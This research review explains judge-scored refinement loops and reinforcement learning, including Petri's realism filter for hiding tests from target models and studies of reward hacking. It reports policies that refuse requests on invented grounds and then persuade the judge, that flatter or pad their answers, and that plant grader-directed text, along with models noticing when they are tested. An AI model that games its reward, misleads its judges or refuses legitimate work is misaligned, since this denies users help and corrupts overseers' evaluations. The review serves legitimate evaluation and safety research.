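| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including the given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on the number of rounds. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality scores levelled off after about three rounds, so the researchers set the limit there. But a fixed limit wastes computing time on drafts that were good from the start. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) weighs the expected gain from another round against the computing time it takes, and derives a single threshold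 that applies in every round. In the paper's experiments, this rule consistently did better than a fixed limit.

Another method is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that revisions are large at first and soon become small, and suggests stopping once the changes have stayed below a threshold for several rounds. In the choral speaking run, the third revision changed nothing, so this rule could have avoided the later rounds.

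These rules save money, but they don't measure whether the text is improving. A text can stop changing when it is a polished but false translation, and a threshold on the judge's score will pass a text that the judge overrates. The loop should keep every version, including the original, and a held-out judge or a person should choose among them. For a loop that will run thousands of times, the developer could have people grade the output of each round on a small sample of texts, then limit the loop to the number of rounds at which their scores peak.

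### Making test scenarios look real

AI safety researchers use similar loops to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic developed Petri, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs now runs with the UK's AI Security Institute. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes three roles. An auditor model turns a short instruction into a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools. A target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation for problems such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

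The test is less informative if the target detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to one scenario with "I think you're testing me", and Fortune (2025) reports that such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment.

Petri has an optional realism filter that works like a refinement loop. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* explains that a judge grades each message or simulated tool result from 0 to 1 before it reaches the target. By default, a grade of at least 0.6 passes. If the grade is lower, the auditor receives feedback on what revealed the test and tries again. The judge looks for signs of a test, such as placeholder names like "Acme Corp", suspiciously round numbers and documents that are too clean. A well-written document can get a low grade because real ones often contain boilerplate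 and odd formatting.

The realism judge also receives the instruction behind the scenario, so it can allow for strange features that the test requires. The auditor's own model does the grading unless the user chooses a separate one, and this same arrangement caused trouble with the essays.

The filter seems to reduce remarks about being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results for ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative drop in signs of test awareness was 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with rewritten instructions and 47.3% with both. A drop of 47.3% would reduce a rate of 13% to about 7%.

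This is better evidence than a rise in the filter's own grades, because it measures how the target reacted. But Anthropic had also revised the scenarios by hand to reduce these remarks, and had no firm evidence about awareness that the target didn't express. Some models also took less initiative in the more realistic tests. Anthropic's researchers read those transcripts and found that the opportunities for misbehaviour had become so subtle that some targets seemed to miss them.

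In a newer method, described in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted each action, a second copy of the target model criticised it, and the auditor revised it. The target model then chose the version it judged more realistic. The main test ran four of these chains in parallel, each with two revisions, and the winners competed in a knockout tournament.

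The researchers also gave the target model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test about half the time.

| Target model | Test chosen as more realistic, standard Petri | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
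| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The same model supplied the criticism, chose the revisions and judged the transcripts, so the scores in the table don't come from a held-out judge. The scores for remarks about being tested are more independent, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them. These scores fell for all four targets, although GPT-5.5's were already very low. In a longer, eleven-round version with Opus 5 as the only judge, Sonnet 4.6's average score fell from 13% to 2% of the scale.

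A target that makes fewer remarks can still recognise a test. When asked to compare, Opus 4.8 still picked the real conversation 93% of the time. The two measures can also change separately. When Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the targets inside real coding software instead of a simulation, Sonnet 4.6 chose the test as more realistic 21% of the time, up from 9%, but the scores for remarks hardly changed.

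Real material may help at least as much as repeated criticism. When Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases in five coding scenarios, a judge found the test more realistic 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The loop was tested on different scenarios with a different judge, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The loop also made the tests follow their original instructions less closely. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Adding rounds of revision increased realism the most but steadily lowered this score, while adding parallel drafts without revision barely improved realism. The tests that stayed close to their instructions still became more realistic.

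Ahlqvist and colleagues traced GPT-5.5's larger drift to its critiques. In a small experiment with ten scenarios, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the tests kept to their purpose only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques took the test's specific goal into account, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's.

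## Reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward

Unlike a revision loop, reinforcement learning changes the generator, so the effects carry over to later answers. In this setting, researchers call the generator the policy and the judge's score the reward.

### How four scores become an update

Many recent studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each training step has four parts:

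1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the policy's weights so that the words of above-average answers become more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

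Suppose the policy writes four versions of the clinic notice, and the judge scores them 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a high-scoring answer is beautifully written but falsely states that the pharmacy is shut, the update makes that false sentence more likely along with the good ones. Training over many prompts will correct this only if the judge gives lower scores to answers that contain false sentences.

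Subtracting the average removes any error that is the same for every answer, so a judge that always scores two points too high does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Scores of 5.97, 5.99, 6.01 and 6.03 produce the same advantages as 3, 5, 7 and 9, so when the answers are about equally good, tiny quirks in the judge's scores can affect the update as much as real differences would. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

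GRPO also limits how much each step can change the policy. For example, it may give no credit for making a token more than 1.3 times as likely as it was when the policy generated it. But the limit resets with each new batch of answers, so hundreds of steps can still move the policy far from its starting point.

### The penalty for drifting

Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

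objective = average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence is the average of log(p / q) over text that the policy generates, where p and q are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to that text. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy increasingly favours text that the starting model rarely generated. The developer sets β, the weight of the penalty.

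Suppose the starting model ends 10% of its replies with a compliment to the reader, and the judge wrongly adds half a point for this. If training raises the share to 90%, the average score goes up by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about 1.76. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of the scores, this change raises the training objective at β = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.18, but lowers it at β = 1, where the penalty is 1.76. A real improvement that was just as rare at the start and earned the same half point would face the same penalty for the same increase, because the KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

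### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested which kinds of judge are safe to train against. They measured the policies against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that stood in for human preference. This model scored answers from 0 to 9 to produce about 164,000 training examples, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores.

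Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained further with a reward for giving scores close to gpt-oss-120b's.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as in G-Eval. The policies then answered 1,000 new prompts, and both gpt-oss-120b and the judges used to train them scored the answers. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before this training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with them.

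| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, but no imitation of gpt-oss-120b | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | High scores |

Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them. With non-reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

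A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether training on its scores would lead to reward hacking. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still led to hacking, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with lower agreement did not. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the table wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average. Policies trained on a version that wrote 43 tokens showed more severe hacking than those trained on a version that wrote 200.

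### Outputs that misled other judges too

The policies' answers weaken the apparently strong case that these results make for reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked. It declined requests on invented grounds, then added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was correct.

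The judge's prompt already included an instruction to treat text written to get a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues tried several stricter prompts, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The two Qwen policies scored lower. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the Llama policy scored only 39.1%.

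A pairwise judge was no safer. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time, which took about six times as long. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by misleading the judge. Both scores include the benchmark's correction for style, which removed only a small part of the inflation. Without it, the creative writing score was 99.2%.

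By the experiment's standard, the policies trained with reasoning judges did not hack the reward, because gpt-oss-120b's scores rose along with the training judge's. But a person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would call that a failure. gpt-oss-120b, which stood in for human raters, did not penalise such refusals, probably because the reasoning judges had learned from its reasoning and shared many of its errors. Reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b did not produce policies that it rated highly. This fits the explanation, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that detailed supervision makes better judges.

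The study included no human ratings of the policies' answers, so it can't show whether training with reasoning judges led to better writing than training with other judges at any stage, including before the policies found their strategy. Both of the misled outside judges are OpenAI models from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to mislead.

### Conversation that stopped sounding natural

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) includes human judgements. The study trained Qwen2.5 3B to write the next turn of an everyday conversation. A judge based on the same model set the reward by comparing the generated turn with the one the human had written. The judge gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the human's turn.

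The judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy reasoned before replying. Two people then compared 100 turns from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The table also gives the average log-probability that each model assigned to real turns. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Log-probability of real turns | Win rate against real turns |
|---|---|---|
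| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |
| Imitation of real turns | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Imitation of real turns, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons, but the policies trained against the judge won none. They wrote long, repetitive and over-polite turns, full of needless reassurance and questions. A long turn is an easy way to cover everything in the real one, and the reward did not include naturalness.

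Gandhi and colleagues also considered rewarding style, but left it out because even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, gave style scores that correlated with people's at only 0.35. They later added a term for length, and the policy raised its score in other ways.

Claude Opus 4.5 was less prone to overrating these turns, though the paper gives no figures. The researchers couldn't afford to use it for training. Having it score a small sample every hundred steps or so would have cost far less and might have revealed the problem early.

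Imitating real turns avoided the problem because it involved no judge. But imitation needs a human example for every prompt, which this dataset had but many writing tasks lack.

### Rubrics as rewards

Another approach is to replace the overall grade with a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

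reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight, where "met" is 1 or 0.

A rubric for the clinic notice might give a weight of 2 to the closing day, 1 to rebooking and 1 to the pharmacy. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Specific criteria should reduce the effect of the judge's biases, and they let a developer see which criteria the answer met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using a judge's score as the reward. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and gpt-oss-120b in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results against the same rubrics.

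At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or crediting a point that the answer only implied.

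A judge that applied the rubric correctly could still reward worse answers. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while conciseness dropped by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

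The rubrics' weighting may explain this, since about 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain and under 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. The conversational policy had a similar incentive, because its judge rewarded completeness and had no criterion for saying too much. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, and they had no human ratings of overall quality.

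### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one themselves:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise in the answer and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one, using Qwen3 4B as the policy. They recorded the bonus and the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the bonus rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

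Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, beginning between steps 68 and 478. It often damaged the policy's abilities. Training without a bonus raised the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The damage could go undetected on a benchmark that relies on a judge. After instruction-following training, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy did slightly better, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this policy's habits matched the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

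An explicit bonus is cruder than a natural bias, and the "ordinary" score comes from a judge with biases of its own. But the method gives an approximate starting point for the hacking, against which researchers can test detectors.

Wang and colleagues built such a detector from a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often the shortcut occurred and narrowed down when it began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from one run in which the hacking began so gradually that the reference range for its start spanned 142 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six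 cases. An over-polite answer can look harmless by itself, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every answer is over-polite.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it gave those answers when the rubric was removed. This probability rises as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. It peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end of training. A developer could use this probability to decide when to stop, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

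### Do KL penalties help?

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Liu and colleagues tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the Llama policy hacked the reward at every one. Gandhi and colleagues used a KL penalty, but their policy's output still lost all naturalness. Their paper gives the weight as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

A KL penalty did help in an experiment by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge was Qwen2.5 1.5B, which saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The researchers could check the true accuracy with a program:

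| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%. In such runs, policies produced answers filled with brackets and made-up formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. The penalty prevented the collapse, but it can also limit real gains in accuracy. When a program rather than the judge supplied the reward, the smaller policy reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one.

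### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation, the method in the last row, doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. The gradient shows how the average reward would change with small changes to the policy's weights, and its length is a measure of steepness. The method penalises steepness:

objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)².

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks in the judge's score. If one arrangement of brackets earns an undeserved high score, a slightly different one may not, even though the true quality is the same. True quality should usually vary more smoothly, so a policy that avoids regions where the score changes steeply should stay where the judge is more accurate. In their experiments, the gradient grew as the hacking began.

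To apply the penalty, the algorithm calculates the gradient at the current weights and again after a small shift along that gradient, then uses the difference. In one set of runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes over seven seconds.

The mathematics results are good evidence because a program checked the answers. When a program also supplied the reward and the regularisation was the same, the two policies reached 56.2% and 75.7%, well above the figures in the table for training on the judge's score.

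The method avoids sharp peaks in the judge's score, but a judge can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. If it overrates long, polite answers, changing a few words won't alter the score much, so the score has no sharp peak there. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms, and it matters for fluency. They did not observe it, but their policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and no experiment measured naturalness. The method might have done little for Gandhi and colleagues' conversations.

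### Changing the rubric, or the judge

To keep the policy from relying on the same shortcut throughout training, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison within the group is fair.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy on separate questions. On science questions, dropout slowed the decline in Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy but did not stop it: the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Between steps 400 and 600, the average score was 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with it. Training without dropout had peaked at 67.5 near step 200, so stopping there would have helped more, but the developer would have needed a second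 judge or some other signal to identify the peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

Using a stronger judge is the most direct way to reduce reward hacking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the judge cut the loss of overall quality, measured without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95. On science questions, the loss fell from 1.65 to 0.31. A stronger judge is expensive, however, because it has to grade every answer at every step. Yang and colleagues put the price of their checking judge at 20 times that of their training judge.

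A judge's strength also depends on how hard the policy searches for ways to exploit it. In these runs gpt-oss-120b was the better judge, but Liu and colleagues' Llama policy learned to mislead the same model.

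## Which of a judge's errors will training exploit?

A policy may find one of a judge's errors within fifty training steps and never find another. Three studies from 2026 tested which errors a policy finds and how far it exploits them. All three used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, and their judges graded correctness instead of fluency. The results are still relevant to fluency, because a judge without a reference can mistake a plausible text for a correct one.

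### Errors that a policy can trigger

A high error rate isn't always dangerous. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards from judge models and programs, and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a judge gives one point to each answer it accepts, and accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of how they are written. A right answer then earns 0.5 points more on average than a wrong one. With a perfect judge the difference would be 1 point, but the smaller difference still pushes the policy in the right direction.

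In one of the surveyed experiments, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5 7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. It reached 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

Systematic errors depend on a feature of the text, so a policy can learn to produce that feature. In another surveyed experiment, the checker had a false positive tied to a single keyword, and the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without this fault. But the policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

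A judge's false-positive rate alone is a poor guide to what training will do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held that rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrongly accepted answer. It reports that this sharing can either amplify or suppress reward hacking.

### Self-play against a judge without a reference

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 4B on its own verdicts (self-play). The model wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training with direct preference optimisation made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A program checked accuracy separately, and its results did not affect training.

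Zhou also prevented the policy from reasoning at length before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge passed 94% of the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong, so the policy hadn't found a formatting trick. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct final answers instead, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation.

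The gap between pass rate and accuracy could be large because accuracy was low. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so at an accuracy of 0.20 the gap can't exceed 0.80. The observed gap was 0.74. When the policy could reason first, it started with an accuracy of 0.84 on a related set of problems, so there were few errors for the judge to accept, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09.

The inflation also depended partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate increased.

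### Three judges instead of one

One possible defence is to add judges from other model families. Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B grade the same answers as Qwen3 4B, and a strict ensemble accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted in the run where the ensemble was strictest.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
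| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The ensemble was barely stricter than Llama alone. It accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over all three runs, compared with the roughly 47% it would have accepted if the three judges had made independent errors. It also accepted only about 64% of the right answers in the run shown in the table.

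Translation metrics also made overlapping errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Using the ensemble as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, a larger judge not used in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after, while the policy's true accuracy didn't change. A developer who relied on that held-out judge would have wrongly concluded that the policy had improved.

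### Answering before judging

Zhou attributes these errors to anchoring, meaning that the answer shown to the judge influences its assessment of the problem. Even when told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, Qwen3 4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 test problems.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. The verdict counts as acceptance only if the two answers match. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the candidate answer was still in the prompt. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had finished gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

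If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The comparison doesn't fully isolate anchoring, because the new procedure also replaced the judge's opinion with an exact match, and some of the improvement may come from that stricter rule.

Zhou then used the answers the judge gave with the candidate hidden as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

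Having a judge write its own solution first also requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge select among 16 candidate programs, then measuring how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the share of selected programs that worked. Writing a solution first reduced this excess from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

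The larger obstacle for writing tasks is that the method needs an exact match. Two fluent versions of the clinic notice will use different words, so a judge can't grade fluency by writing its own version and comparing. The idea looks more promising for judging meaning. A judge could answer "Is the pharmacy open on Monday?" from the original notice, then answer it again in a separate call that contains only the rewrite, and a program could compare the two answers. Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work, so the idea is untested there.

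### Better judges and deeper exploitation

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate models as policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K with GRPO and no KL penalty. The four main judges were Llama 3.2 3B and three Qwen2.5 models at least as large as the policies. Wang later added three judges for the smaller policy and one very small judge for the larger policy, making 12 combinations. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's reply.

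Acceptance of answers to new problems rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. But average accuracy on those problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations.

Wang trained the policies again with true labels as the reward, to check whether they could learn from so little training. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it probably failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so Wang can't attribute its failure to improve to the judges, although its accuracy fell sharply under several of them.

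One accepted solution shows how ordinary the errors were. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest judge, gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1.

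The wording doesn't reveal the mistake, just as the fluent clinic rewrite doesn't reveal that the pharmacy is open. A judge that had worked out 41 first would have rejected the solution. Of 220 accepted wrong answers that a language model sorted by their first error, 127 had the wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. In nearly every combination, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so padding can't explain the result.

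Some judges resisted much better than others. Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 33% at the start:

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
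|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate).

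A depth of 0 means that training made the judge no easier to fool, and 1 means that the judge accepted every wrong answer by the end. Better judges tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between depth and AUC across the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the best judge accepted almost three times as many wrong answers after training as before. Size did not reliably predict how easily a judge was fooled across model families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 47%, 76% and 89%.

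Exploitation might depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, rather than on the judge alone. For the speed of exploitation, two comparisons that Wang chose in advance are evidence against this. In one, the judge and policy with the larger gap in ability reached the halfway point in depth 3.5 times sooner.

The twelve combinations of judge and policy can't show whether the gap or the judge's AUC correlates more strongly with speed and depth. Wang calculated the gap from the AUC and the policy's accuracy, so the two measures rise and fall together for any one policy, and there were only two policies. The interval for the difference between the correlations included zero for both speed and depth. The combinations also shared judges and policies, so the published intervals are too narrow. A developer can't tell from these results whether a judge that is good enough for today's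 policy will remain so as the policy improves.

### Exposure: which pattern comes first

Measures of overall quality don't show which error a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. Unlike Zhou and Wang's judges, theirs had the correct answer to compare with, yet some still accepted texts that contained no solution. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns, including stray punctuation, bare claims to be correct, opening phrases with nothing after them, and text disguised as an instruction to the grader.

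Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Exposure is the number of times per step that this should happen at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern.

Here is an invented example with 256 answers per step:

| Pattern | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
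| A | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |

Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit pattern A first, because A would produce more than twice as many undeserved rewards per step as B. An audit of the judge alone would instead rank B as the greater danger.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a Qwen2.5 1.5B policy and seven judges, using 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that had the pattern and that the judge wrongly marked correct had risen by at least 5 points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. In 5 of those 12 runs, it had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate.

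The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether training would exploit them. On hard problems, the policy exploited one judge, which had an accuracy of 97.9%, in all three runs. It exploited the model that judge had been fine-tuned from, which had an accuracy of 93.3%, in only one of three runs.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Patterns took hold after earning between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards, so the starting step was close to inversely proportional to exposure. According to the fitted formula, pattern A in the example would take hold at about step 89 and pattern B at about step 243. But B probably wouldn't take hold within 300 steps, because no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 did so in the main runs.

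Repairing one error often just changed which error the policy exploited. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs. In two others, they rejected the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure predicted the exploited pattern in three of these four runs, and the false-positive rate in none.

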